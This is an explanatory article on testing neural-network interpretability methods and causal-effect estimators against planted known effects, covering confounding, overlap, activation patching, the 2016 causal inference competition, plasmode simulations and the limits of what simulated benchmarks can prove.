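# Testing Interpretability Methods Against Known Causal Effects

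## Causal effects, confounding and activations: the background

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Many of its methods score how much each part of the input or network, such as a word or a group of internal units, mattered to the output. These scores are causal claims because they imply how much the output would have changed if that part had been different. They are hard to check because, for most networks, nobody knows the correct scores.

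Statisticians have worked for about a century on the same difficulty in medicine and the social sciences. Their field, causal inference, estimates the effects of causes from data. Much of its vocabulary carries over to neural networks, as does the practice of testing a method on data to which the statisticians have added a known effect.

### Potential outcomes

Suppose a patient either takes a drug (A = 1) or does not (A = 0), and Y measures their health a month later. The potential-outcomes framework, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in the 1920s, assigns the patient two outcomes from the start: Y(1), their health if they take the drug, and Y(0), their health if they do not. The drug's effect on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes happens. The other is the counterfactual, and more data on the same patient will not reveal it. Paul Holland called this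 "the fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. According to Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, this problem is why causal questions differ in kind from questions of prediction.

Researchers therefore usually settle for the average treatment effect over many units, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which is an example of an estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator as a procedure that approximates it from data. The two are easy to confuse. If two procedures give different numbers, one may be faulty, or they may have different estimands.

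A drug's average effect is easy to estimate in a randomised experiment. A coin toss decides who takes the drug, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and the estimate is the difference between their mean outcomes.

### Confounding, overlap and heterogeneity

Without the coin, doctors decide who gets the drug. Of 1,000 patients, half are in good general health (U = 1) and half are not (U = 0). Doctors give the drug to 80% of the healthy patients and 20% of the others. The outcome is Y = A + 2U, so the drug adds 1 for every patient, and good health adds 2 with or without the drug.

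| Patients | Treated: number | Treated: mean Y | Untreated: number | Untreated: mean Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 400 | 3 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| U = 0 | 100 | 1 | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone | 500 | 2.6 | 500 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The raw difference in the bottom row is more than twice the true effect. Healthy patients make up 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group, and being healthy adds 2 points to the outcome, so the difference in health adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the comparison. This is confounding. U is a common cause of treatment and outcome, which makes their association differ from the causal effect. Adjusting for U means comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same U. The difference is 1 within each row above the bottom one, and so is the average of those rows weighted by their number of patients. The adjustment works because, among patients with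 the same U, who gets the drug is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding.

If nobody recorded U, the analyst has only the bottom row. A larger sample would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise but would not move it towards 1. The individual outcomes don't reveal the problem either. Among the treated, 80% have Y = 3 and 20% have Y = 1; among the untreated, 20% have Y = 2 and 80% have Y = 0. A randomised trial of a drug with a true average effect of 2.2 could produce exactly these percentages. An analyst who sees only A and Y cannot distinguish the two cases without knowledge from outside the data, so the effect is "not identified". Cinelli and colleagues stress that the assumptions needed to identify it are untestable.

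Adjustment has a second requirement, called overlap or positivity, which is that every kind of unit must have some chance of receiving each treatment, or in symbols 0 < Pr(A = 1 | U) < 1. The table meets it with its two cells of 100 patients. Suppose instead that the doctors treated every healthy patient and none of the others. Those two cells would be empty, all 500 treated patients would have Y = 3, and all 500 untreated patients would have Y = 0. Even an analyst with a perfect record of U could not find a treated and an untreated patient with the same U to compare. The rule Y = A + 2U would fit the data, but so would Y = 3A, in which the drug accounts for the whole difference, and Y = 3U, in which it has no effect. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) points out that where overlap fails, the estimate depends on the shape the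 analyst has assumed for the outcome.

The drug in the table also has the same effect on everyone, which real treatments seldom do. If it instead added 1 for healthy patients and subtracted 1 for the rest, the average effect would be zero, even though the drug would change the health of all 1,000 people. The average effect would be +0.6 among those who took it, 80% of whom are healthy, and −0.6 among those who did not. This variation in the size or sign of an effect across units or conditions is called effect heterogeneity. Because of it, "the effect of the drug" has several correct values, depending on whom one averages over. Dorie and colleagues therefore had to choose an average before running a contest to test how well 30 methods recovered simulated effects, and they chose the average over the treated.

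### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020), and each layer adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It does no processing itself, but it is the only channel through which one layer can affect another.

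A standard layer makes its additions in two steps, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

The attention step consists of many heads operating in parallel. Each head copies information from the stream at some token positions to the stream at another, so the end of a sentence can depend on a name at its beginning. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then applies a nonlinear function at each position separately. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming information and recalling facts, though the split between the functions of attention and MLPs is only rough. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

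An activation is the set of numbers that a component, such as a head or an MLP, produces on a particular input. Activations change with the prompt, while the weights, which are the numbers learned during training, stay the same.

Activations sit between the prompt and the answer, and causal inference has a word for a variable in that position. A mediator is a variable on the path from treatment to outcome. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of a study on how a younger brother affects a first child's education. A brother may take up family resources directly. He may also lead parents who wanted a boy to stop having children, and then family size is the mediator. In a transformer the treatment is the choice between two prompts, the outcome is some measure of the model's output, and each component's activation M is a mediator. Part of the total effect of switching prompts passes through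 M. To isolate it, one keeps the prompt at a′ and gives M the value it would have had under the other prompt, a:

natural indirect effect = E[Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))].

The first term combines one condition with the value the mediator would have had under another. Nobody can observe this for a family, but a researcher can produce it for a network by running the model again with one activation overwritten.

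### Probes, gradients and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. In Joshi and colleagues' example, if a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer. This doesn't show that the layer helps produce the refusal. An earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal, like U in the drug example.

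Activation patching intervenes on a model's activations. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the first, the model gets a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it gets a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If "Paris" returns in the third run, the component is important for producing that answer. A common measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means fully restored. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run is called denoising, and putting a corrupted activation into a clean run is called noising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats both as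 estimators within mediation analysis, and notes that "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" are other names for the same family of computations.

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which adds up. Gradient attributions are the cheap alternative. A gradient is the rate at which the output would change if one nudged an input or an activation slightly, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all components together. Attribution patching multiplies each gradient by the difference between the component's activations in the two runs:

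estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient in this run.

This formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, but networks are nonlinear. Suppose the output rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 0.5 in this run and 3 in the other, the gradient is 1 and the formula predicts a change of 2.5, but swapping the activation adds only 0.5. If the activation starts at 3 instead, the gradient is zero, so the formula wrongly predicts that the swap has no effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes one fix, which is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

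### When the rankings disagree

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared direct attribution and noising patching as ways of ranking components in reward models, the networks that score answers during chatbot training. Direct attribution splits the reward exactly into one term per component, which is possible because the final stream is a sum and the reward is a weighted sum of its entries. On one pair of answers in Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter model, the top three components by attribution were the MLPs of the last three layers. The top three by patching were the MLPs of the first two layers and the attention step of the first. The rank correlation across all 64 components was −0.445. On two other pairs it was weaker (−0.255 and −0.067), but none of the three results supports using one ranking in place of the other.

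Nadaf argues that the two rankings differ because the methods measure different things. Attribution measures what a component adds to the final sum, and patching measures how far the reward depends on it once the rest of the network has reacted. This is a fair defence, but it leaves open which quantity should be the estimand, and so which components to call important for the model's preference. An early MLP may top a patching ranking merely because everything downstream depends on it. Zhang and Nanda set aside the first three layers of GPT-2 XL in one experiment because the first MLP strongly affects that model's output whatever the task.

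That defence does not apply to attribution patching, which is meant to approximate activation patching. How closely it does so varies between studies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) favours the method but reports a weak fit between the two sets of scores (R² = 0.27). In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found almost no correlation (0.006) for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. With their own replacement for the gradient, the correlation was 0.956. But in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, and the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 heads. Attribution patching may work better on heads than on MLPs, but the studies also used different tasks and models.

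All these comparisons take activation patching as the standard, but its results can depend on how the prompts are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, by swapping the key words for similar ones and by adding random noise to the key words' embeddings. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak of importance at the MLPs around layer 16, but the peak nearly disappeared when words were swapped instead. In a smaller GPT-2 model, on a task that requires working out which of two people received something, the two methods picked out different sets of attention heads.

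Barez and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) built a benchmark, *MIB*, to test whether new methods are real improvements. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest based on it, which scored rankings of network components on their faithfulness. The organisers kept a subset of the network, known as a circuit, and measured how closely it reproduced the full network's output, repeating this for circuits of several sizes. A high score means that the chosen components are enough to reproduce the behaviour on the tested prompts. Two quite different rankings could both score highly, and the scores would not show which one had the components in the right order. To find out which ranking is right, an experimenter has to build a causal effect of known size, called a planted effect, into the system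 and then see which method finds it.

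## How causal-inference simulators plant a known effect

Statisticians plant a known effect by writing a program that simulates the data. The program generates both potential outcomes for every unit, with and without treatment, so the statisticians can calculate the true effect. The program then deletes one of the two, so an estimator gets only one outcome per unit, as it would with real data.

### The construction

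The drug example from the background section is already a small simulator, if the analyst has a record of each patient's health.

1. Choose the covariates X, the recorded characteristics of each unit, either by drawing them from a formula or by taking them from real records. Here 500 patients are in good health (X = 1) and 500 are not (X = 0).
2. Choose a treatment rule, e(x) = Pr(A = 1 | X = x), also known as the propensity score. Here e(1) = 0.8 and e(0) = 0.2.
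3. Choose an outcome surface, a formula for both potential outcomes given the covariates, usually with random noise added. Here Y(a) = a + 2X, without noise.
4. Compute the true effect by averaging Y(1) − Y(0) over whichever group the estimand names. Here it is 1 for any group.
5. Hide the counterfactuals. Keep Y(1) for treated patients and Y(0) for the others, and pass only X, A and Y to the estimator.
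6. Score the estimator. The raw difference in means is 2.2, an error of 1.2. Adjusting for X gives 1, which is exactly right.

Confounding requires X to appear in both the treatment rule and the outcome surface. Overlap depends only on the treatment rule, and effect heterogeneity depends only on the outcome surface. An experimenter can therefore change one of these difficulties while leaving the others nearly unchanged.

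An estimator can do well on a single noisy data set by luck, so simulators generate hundreds or thousands of data sets from the same rules. Bias is the average error across these data sets, and root mean squared error also accounts for how much the estimates scatter. Coverage is the share of data sets in which the method's 95% confidence interval contains the true effect, which should be 95%. Methods that estimate an effect for each unit are also scored on the root-mean-square gap between the estimated and true individual effects, called PEHE.

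### The 2016 competition

Researchers who propose an estimator usually also write the simulations that test it, and they know their own method better than competing methods. In the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference competition, however, Dorie and colleagues wrote the simulator and other researchers submitted the methods.

The covariates came from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, which followed more than 55,000 pregnancies between 1959 and 1974. The organisers imagined a study of how birth weight affects a child's IQ, picked 58 covariates that a researcher might adjust for, and kept the 4,802 complete records. They simulated the treatment and the outcome but kept the real covariates, with their natural correlations and their mix of counts, categories and continuous measurements.

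For each data set, the program assembled a treatment rule and an outcome surface from randomly chosen terms, such as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₁)f₄(x₂). The difficulty settings controlled the choice:

| Setting | What the program changes | Main levels |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | Types of term in the two formulas | Linear; polynomial up to cubic; steps and kinks; an exponential term (outcome only) |
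| Share treated | Baseline rate of treatment | 35% or 65% |
| Overlap | A large penalty on treatment in one corner of the covariate space | Penalty or no penalty |
| Alignment | Chance of copying a term from the treatment rule into the outcome surface | About 25% or 75% |
| Heterogeneity | Number of outcome terms that interact with treatment | None, about 3 or about 6 |

The overlap penalty is a term, −C × 1[x_j > b] × 1[x_k ≤ c], added to the log-odds of treatment, where C is large and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Units with this combination of extreme values almost never get the treatment, whatever the other terms in the formula are. The organisers measured the average distance from a unit to its nearest neighbour with the opposite treatment, and the penalty raised the median of this average only from 4.31 to 4.75.

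Alignment controls how many of the terms that affect treatment also affect the outcome. If age affects treatment through a linear term, and affects the outcome through both a linear and a squared term, only the linear term can bias the estimate. When alignment is low, few of the 58 covariates are true confounders, and a method may struggle to identify them.

The organisers kept 77 of the 216 possible combinations of settings and generated 100 data sets for each, 7,700 in all. Half of the 30 methods were automatic programs that ran on every data set. Analysts applied the other half by hand to a sample of 20 data sets.

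Most of the automatic methods had bias and root mean squared error of at most about 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome. The median true effect was 0.68 standard deviations. The four best submissions fitted the outcome surface flexibly. One was BART, which adds up many small decision trees. Another combined the predictions of several models (Super Learner) and then applied a correction aimed at the treatment effect (TMLE). Methods that fitted only the treatment rule flexibly did worse.

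Even good methods produced unreliable confidence intervals. BART's 95% intervals contained the true effect about 82% of the time, and those of Super Learner with TMLE about 83%. After the contest, the organisers added the TMLE correction to BART, which brought coverage close to 95% but made the intervals about 50% longer. Of the 24 automatic methods, including late entries and the organisers' own variants, nine had coverage below 75%.

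Nonlinear outcomes, heterogeneous effects and low alignment caused the most difficulty. But the settings explained only 5% of the variation in error (on a log scale) across methods and data sets. Differences between methods explained 37%, and more than half remained unexplained. The settings mattered far more for weak methods. The 77 settings explained 41% of the variation in error for a plain linear model, but only 5% for BART. Difficulty settings may therefore help identify a poor method but do little to distinguish between two good ones.

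The competition assumed no unmeasured confounding, so every confounder was among the 58 covariates, and the entrants knew this. Dorie and colleagues explain that with a hidden confounder they would have had to invent science for the entrants to guess at, or borrow a real theory that some teams would know better than others. They also made sure that every treated unit had comparable untreated ones. The results therefore show how well methods adjust for measured confounders.

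### Hiding a confounder

To break that assumption, a simulator needs a variable that enters both the treatment rule and the outcome surface but never reaches the estimator. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (2025) uses a small design of this kind, adapted from earlier work by Nathan Kallus and colleagues. Each unit has a recorded covariate X, drawn evenly from −2 to 2, and a hidden U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One number, Γ (gamma), limits how far U can shift the odds of treatment among units with the same X:

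1/Γ ≤ odds(A = 1 | X, U) / odds(A = 1 | X) ≤ Γ.

At Γ = 1, U has no influence on who gets the treatment. In the drug example, the odds of treatment are 4 for healthy patients, 1/4 for the others and 1 overall, so Γ = 4. To vary the strength there, one can treat healthy patients with probability Γ/(1 + Γ) and the others with probability 1/(1 + Γ). If health goes unrecorded, the analyst is left with the raw difference, which works out as

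1 + 2(Γ − 1)/(Γ + 1).

That is the true effect of 1 plus a bias. The estimate is 1 at Γ = 1, about 1.67 at Γ = 2, 2.2 at Γ = 4 and 2.6 at Γ = 9. The 2 in the formula is the effect of health on the outcome. If that effect were zero, the estimate would be unbiased at every Γ, so Γ alone does not determine the bias. The 2025 study raised Γ in steps and found that its own method had lower errors than competing methods even when confounding was strong.

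Other designs use a coefficient to set the hidden variable's influence. In *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), a weighted sum of a recorded covariate and a hidden variable U determines the probability of treatment. The experimenter can increase U's weight without changing the covariate's.

The competition's data can serve the same purpose. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) keeps their covariates and potential outcomes but hides one covariate, x₄₄, as U. It then draws a new treatment with probability

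0.1 + 0.8 Φ(1.5U + 2I + w·X),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, I is an extra random cause of treatment alone, and w is a set of small random weights on the other covariates. Since Φ lies between 0 and 1, the probability of treatment always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Overlap holds however strongly U affects treatment, so a method that fails here cannot blame poor overlap.

That recipe fixes the strength of the hidden confounding. *ProximalFM* (2026) varies it on semi-real data, combining weak or strong confounding with linear or nonlinear formulas and good or poor proxies, which gives eight configurations. A proxy is a recorded variable that carries some information about U, as a blood test might about general health. By comparing configurations, an experimenter can check whether a method that relies on proxies fails because confounding is strong or because its proxies are poor.

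### The plasmode algorithm

The competition's organisers made up their treatment and outcome rules. Drug-safety researchers usually build a plasmode by taking these rules from models fitted to real data and then changing the treatment's effect. *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify* (Karim, 2026) describes a version for binary outcomes, such as death in hospital. In the formulas below, expit(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

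1. Fit two logistic regressions to the real data. The first predicts the outcome from treatment and covariates, and gives a set of covariate coefficients γ. The second predicts treatment from the covariates, and gives an estimated propensity ê(x).
2. Replace the fitted treatment coefficient with a chosen value β, and multiply the covariate coefficients by a confounder-strength multiplier η:

   m(a, x) = expit(α + βa + η x·γ).

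   Add further terms if the effect should vary between patients or the outcome should be nonlinear, then choose α to give the desired overall event rate.
3. Compute the true average effect over the n real patients:

   ψ = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(1, xᵢ) − m(0, xᵢ)].

4. Impose an overlap floor δ on the propensity:

   ẽ(x) = min{max{ê(x), δ}, 1 − δ}.

5. For each simulated data set, resample patients' covariates with replacement, draw A with probability ẽ(x), and draw Y with probability m(A, x).

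If the outcome model has no added terms, η = 0 removes the confounding, because the covariates no longer affect the outcome. At η = 1, the covariates have the influence estimated from the real data. All of this confounding is measured, so the experimenter would have to delete a column before passing the data on to hide some of it.

Karim applied the algorithm to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. The lowest fitted propensity was 0.003, so floors between 0.01 and 0.20 had an effect. Lowering the floor from 0.10 to 0.02 cut the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same information) from 3,606 to 2,802.

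Step 3 is easy to skip because the experimenter has already typed in an effect. In Karim's example, β was log 2, or 0.69, which is the change in the log-odds of death for patients with the same covariates. The average difference in risk was 0.13, and even the log odds ratio for the whole population was 0.62. Scoring against 0.69 would make an estimator that correctly reported a risk difference of 0.13 look badly biased.

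Step 5 matters too, because an older variant that keeps each patient's real treatment and generates only the outcome can lose overlap. With 50 detailed covariates, almost every patient is unique, so each combination of covariates comes with only one treatment, and resampling only adds copies. In Karim's simulations of this variant, 95% intervals from TMLE with machine-learning models contained the true effect only 29% of the time, compared with 94% when the program redrew the treatment with a floor of 0.05. Simpler estimators kept their coverage, but Karim argues that this does not show the design was sound, because their models were too rigid to detect the near-certain treatments.

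### Generators learned from data or drawn at random

A logistic regression may poorly imitate how patients get treatments and respond to them, so *RealCause* (Neal, Huang and Raghupathi, 2020) uses neural networks instead. It samples covariates from the real data, then draws the treatment and the outcome from networks fitted to the same data. Each treatment has its own outcome network on top of a shared one. A single network with the treatment as one more input tended to underestimate the effect, perhaps because it gave that input too little weight among so many covariates.

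After fitting, the user can change three things. The overlap setting κ, between 0 and 1, pushes each unit's propensity p towards whichever extreme is closer:

p′ = κp + (1 − κ) × 1[p ≥ 0.5].

At κ = 0.5, a propensity of 0.7 becomes 0.85 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.15. At κ = 0 the covariates determine the treatment completely. The heterogeneity setting λ, also between 0 and 1, moves the effect at each covariate value, τ(x), towards the overall average τ:

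τ′(x) = λτ(x) + (1 − λ)τ.

At λ = 0, every kind of unit has the same average effect. The third setting multiplies both potential outcomes by s/τ, which makes the average effect s. It also scales the noise by the same factor, so the effect is no easier or harder to detect.

Neal and colleagues report that their statistical tests did not distinguish the generated data from the real data, but caution that such tests lose power with many covariates. They deliberately left hidden confounding out of the generated data so that it could not explain an estimator's failure.

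With Credence, the user can plant hidden confounding as well as an effect. Parikh, Varjao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, let the user write down two functions. One is the effect at each covariate value, τ(x). The other is the bias from hidden confounding:

b(x, a) = E[Y(a) | X = x, A = a] − E[Y(a) | X = x, A = 1 − a].

Here b is the difference there would be in outcomes between units that chose treatment a and units that didn't if all of them had received a. Without hidden confounding, b is zero everywhere. In one experiment, Parikh and colleagues set the treatment effect to zero and b to 0.15(2a − 1), which is +0.15 for the treated and −0.15 for the untreated. The treated would then do better than the untreated by 0.15 whether or not both groups received the treatment, so an analyst who adjusted perfectly for X would report an effect of 0.15 instead of zero.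 Almost all the estimators they tested were biased.

Credence trains its generator to imitate the real data while penalizing it for departing from the user's two functions, τ and b, so the result may be a compromise between these aims. De Vassimon Manela, Battaglia and Evans (2024) object in *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference* that nobody can be sure what effect such data contain without checking afterwards. Their generator, Frugal Flows, takes the average effect and the degree of hidden confounding as model parameters.

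*Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (Yang, Tarp and colleagues, 2026) presents frengression, a related but more flexible method. It has three parts. The first generates covariates and treatment. The second, Y(a) = f(a, ε), gives the outcome if everyone received treatment a, where ε is standard normal noise. For example, if f(a, ε) = a + ε, raising a by 1 raises the average outcome by exactly 1. The third makes ε depend on the covariates and treatment in the observed data, which produces confounding. If sicker patients tend to have low ε and to get the drug, the drug will look worse than it is.

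The user can change f, and with it the effect, without refitting the other parts. However, the noise from the third part must still be standard normal when averaged over the whole population. Training enforces this condition through a term in the loss, so the average effect in the complete records the program generates matches f only as closely as training has met the condition.

*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) uses no real data. The user specifies a range of causal models by setting the number of variables, how densely they are connected, the kinds of formulas and noise, and the proportion of variables to hide. The program draws a model at random from this range, generates data from it, and finds the true effect by simulating the model again with the treatment fixed. For one class of discrete models, Panayiotou and colleagues proved that every data set within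 the user's range has some chance of appearing, though some may be very unlikely. The proportion of hidden variables controls confounding less precisely than Γ or b does, because a hidden variable that affects only the outcome causes no confounding.

| Generator | Source of covariates | Source of the true effect | Hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealCause | Real records | Fitted networks; the user can rescale it | None |
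| Credence | Network fitted to real data | The user's function, through a penalty | The user's function, through a penalty |
| Frengression | Network fitted to real data | The user's choice of f | Assumed absent when fitting |
| CausalProfiler | Random causal model | Simulation with the treatment fixed | The user sets the proportion of hidden variables |

### When individual effects are known

All these programs can generate an outcome under each treatment, but they do not always supply the right counterfactual for each unit. RealCause, for example, fits a separate outcome distribution for each treatment, and these distributions do not determine how a unit's two outcomes are related. If a program draws from them independently, each draw comes from the correct distribution for a unit with those covariates. But the second draw has fresh noise, so it amounts to the outcome of a different unit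 with the same covariates. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, call independence between a unit's two outcomes implausible in practice.

Suppose a drug adds 1 to everyone's outcome, and that noise with a standard deviation of 1 stands for everything else about a patient. If both outcomes contain the same noise, it cancels, and every individual effect is exactly 1. If the program draws the noise twice, the individual effects still average 1, but their variance is 2. About 24% of patients then appear to be harmed by a drug that helps everyone. The general formula, for patients with the same covariates, is

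Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀,

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes and ρ is the correlation between them. Drawing independently sets ρ to zero. Sharing the noise, in this example, sets it to 1.

The average effect is the same with shared or independent noise, both overall and at each covariate value, so RealCause's known averages are sound. Scores for individual effects, however, depend on how the program pairs the outcomes. A method that reported an effect of 1 for every patient would have a PEHE of 0 with shared noise and about 1.41 with independent noise, even though the data it received would follow the same distribution in both cases.

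A simulator has to use the same noise under both treatments to compute the effect on an individual unit. Frengression can do this by keeping the unit's ε and computing f again with the other treatment. CausalProfiler finds the noise values that fit the unit's observed data, changes the treatment, and recomputes the outcome. These counterfactuals are correct for the simulated units because the programmer decided how the noise enters both outcomes.

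Real data do not settle that decision. Wu, Inouye and Xie (2025), in *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals*, stress that a model can match both outcome distributions perfectly and still pair the outcomes wrongly. For a single numerical outcome, the pairs are right if both outcomes depend on the same noise and both rise with it. A patient at the 90th percentile with the drug would then be at the 90th percentile without it too. A trained neural network run without random sampling does not have this problem, because it has no noise to match between runs.

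## What a simulation with a known answer can prove

Poor performance on simulated data with a planted effect can disprove a claim about an estimator, but good performance proves much less. Karim analyzes this asymmetry for plasmodes, simulations that keep real patients' covariates and plant an effect in the outcome.

### Refuting and certifying

An estimator's guarantee usually covers a whole class of situations, so a single exception refutes it. A typical guarantee is that if the data include every confounder, and every patient's probability of treatment lies between 0.05 and 0.95, then 95% confidence intervals will contain the true effect about 95% of the time. If simulated data meet both conditions and coverage is only 80%, the guarantee is false, even if no real hospital resembles the simulation. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 1,000 simulated data sets the standard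 error of a coverage near 95% is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. Sample size matters more, because many guarantees hold only in large samples, and a failure with 200 patients does not refute a claim about 20,000.

Suppose instead that coverage is 95%. The experimenter would like to certify the estimator, or conclude that it will also work on the real population behind the records. This needs a further premise about transfer, such as that the estimator's error on the simulated data is close to its error in the real population. Checking that premise directly requires knowing the real effect, which is what the estimator was supposed to find. Karim allows for other premises, such as a proof that one estimator beats another throughout a class of populations that includes both the simulated and the real one, but the benchmark's results cannot establish those either.

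A simulation's ranking of estimators may also fail to hold in the real population. It is certain to hold only if each estimator's error changes by less than half the smallest gap between the true errors. If two estimators would have errors of 0.016 and 0.018 in the real population, the simulation must reproduce each to within 0.001 to guarantee their order. Karim shows that the closer the simulated distribution is to the real one, the less their true effects can differ, though this limit is looser when overlap is worse. But even a tiny difference between the distributions can reverse the order of two nearly tied estimators, so greater realism doesn't guarantee the right ranking.

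### When a failure counts

Karim's own simulation contains a failure that could be mistaken for a refutation. The simulation used the same 5,735 patients as before, with right-heart catheterization as the treatment and death in hospital as the outcome. The reference setting redrew each patient's treatment with an overlap floor of 0.05. Karim then changed the floor, the strength of confounding or the treatment rule, one at a time, and ran each setting with both a simple and a complex planted outcome formula. Further runs with coarser covariates brought the total to 24 settings, nearly all with 1,000 data sets each.

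The comparison included ten estimators. G-computation fits a model of the outcome, predicts every patient's risk with and without treatment, and averages the difference. Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) models the treatment and weights each patient by one over the estimated probability of the treatment they received. Augmented IPW (AIPW) and TMLE combine an outcome model with a treatment model. Karim ran AIPW and TMLE with logistic regressions and also with Super Learner, which blends several models and did well in the 2016 competition.

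One setting was the older plasmode variant, in which patients keep their real treatments. The table compares coverage there with coverage in the reference setting.

| Estimator | Models | Real treatment kept | Treatment redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-computation | Logistic | 95% | 96% |
| IPW | Logistic | 96% | 95% |
| AIPW | Super Learner | 58% | 94% |
| TMLE | Super Learner | 29% | 94% |

The data in the middle column have no overlap. Karim calculated the overlap floor from the way the data were built, without using any estimator. With patients sorted into a few broad groups, every group contained both treated and untreated patients, and the floor was 0.18. With all 50 covariates, which make almost every patient unique, the floor was 0.00. The guarantees for AIPW and TMLE assume overlap, so the 29% refutes only the claim that TMLE works without it.

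Other checks support this diagnosis. With only six groups of patients, TMLE's coverage returned to 95%. Estimators of this kind keep their estimated propensities above a lower bound to avoid extreme weights. When Karim lowered that bound from 0.10 to 0.01 in the data without overlap, TMLE's bias grew from 0.008 to 0.040. The fitting procedure also caused some of the failure. Cross-fitting uses models fitted to some patients to make predictions for others. In a run of 500 data sets, it raised TMLE's coverage from 31% to 50% and AIPW's from 59% to 80%, but neither came near 95% until overlap was restored.

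*A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (Shaw, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that the design can make simpler estimators look bad too. In one of its simulations, with a rare outcome and 10,000 units, IPW had a bias of 9.4% when units kept their original treatments and almost none when treatments were redrawn. Suppose that the treated patients in the original records happen to be slightly sicker than expected under the treatment rule. If patients keep their treatments, this chance imbalance carries over into every simulated data set and never averages out. It shrinks in larger samples, but no faster than the standard error, so coverage need not improve.

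### Scoring against the wrong estimand

A sound estimator can also seem to fail because the experimenter has scored it against the wrong number. Karim planted a coefficient of 0.69, which doubles the odds of death for patients with the same covariates. This corresponded to a log odds ratio of 0.62 for the whole population and a risk difference of 0.13. The risk difference is on another scale, but 0.69 and 0.62 are both log odds ratios, and confounding does not explain the gap between them. A smaller example with two groups of equal size shows why they differ.

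| Patients | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Higher-risk group | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.57 |

Treatment doubles the odds in both groups, but the odds ratio for the two groups combined is 1.57. Odds are not proportional to risk, so averaging the risks and then converting them to odds gives a smaller ratio. On the log scale, the effect is 0.69 within each group and 0.45 overall. Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility.

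In Karim's simulation, a logistic regression estimate of 0.69 and a weighting estimate of 0.62 for the population log odds ratio could therefore both be right. The experimenter has to compute each estimand from the finished simulator and score each method against the estimand it targets.

### When a method already has the right formula

Shaw and colleagues conclude that plasmodes with redrawn treatments, built from flexible models, are a reliable basis for comparing estimators. Karim also recommends redrawing the treatment but disagrees that this makes the comparison reliable, because of a problem Karim calls projection. The experimenter has to plant the effect through some outcome formula, so an estimator whose model has the same form is correct by construction, an advantage it would rarely have on real data.

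Karim measured this advantage in data with good overlap. The estimators' outcome model was a simple sum of treatment and covariate terms on the log-odds scale. The planted formula either had the same form or also included a nonlinear term and a covariate that changed the treatment's effect. The table gives root mean squared errors.

| Estimator | Planted formula matches | Planted formula is more complex |
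|---|---|---|
| G-computation | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| AIPW (logistic) | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| TMLE (Super Learner) | 0.016 | 0.015 |

G-computation went from best to worst. Each measurement is valid for its own simulated population, but we can't tell from either one which formula is closer to the truth about real patients.

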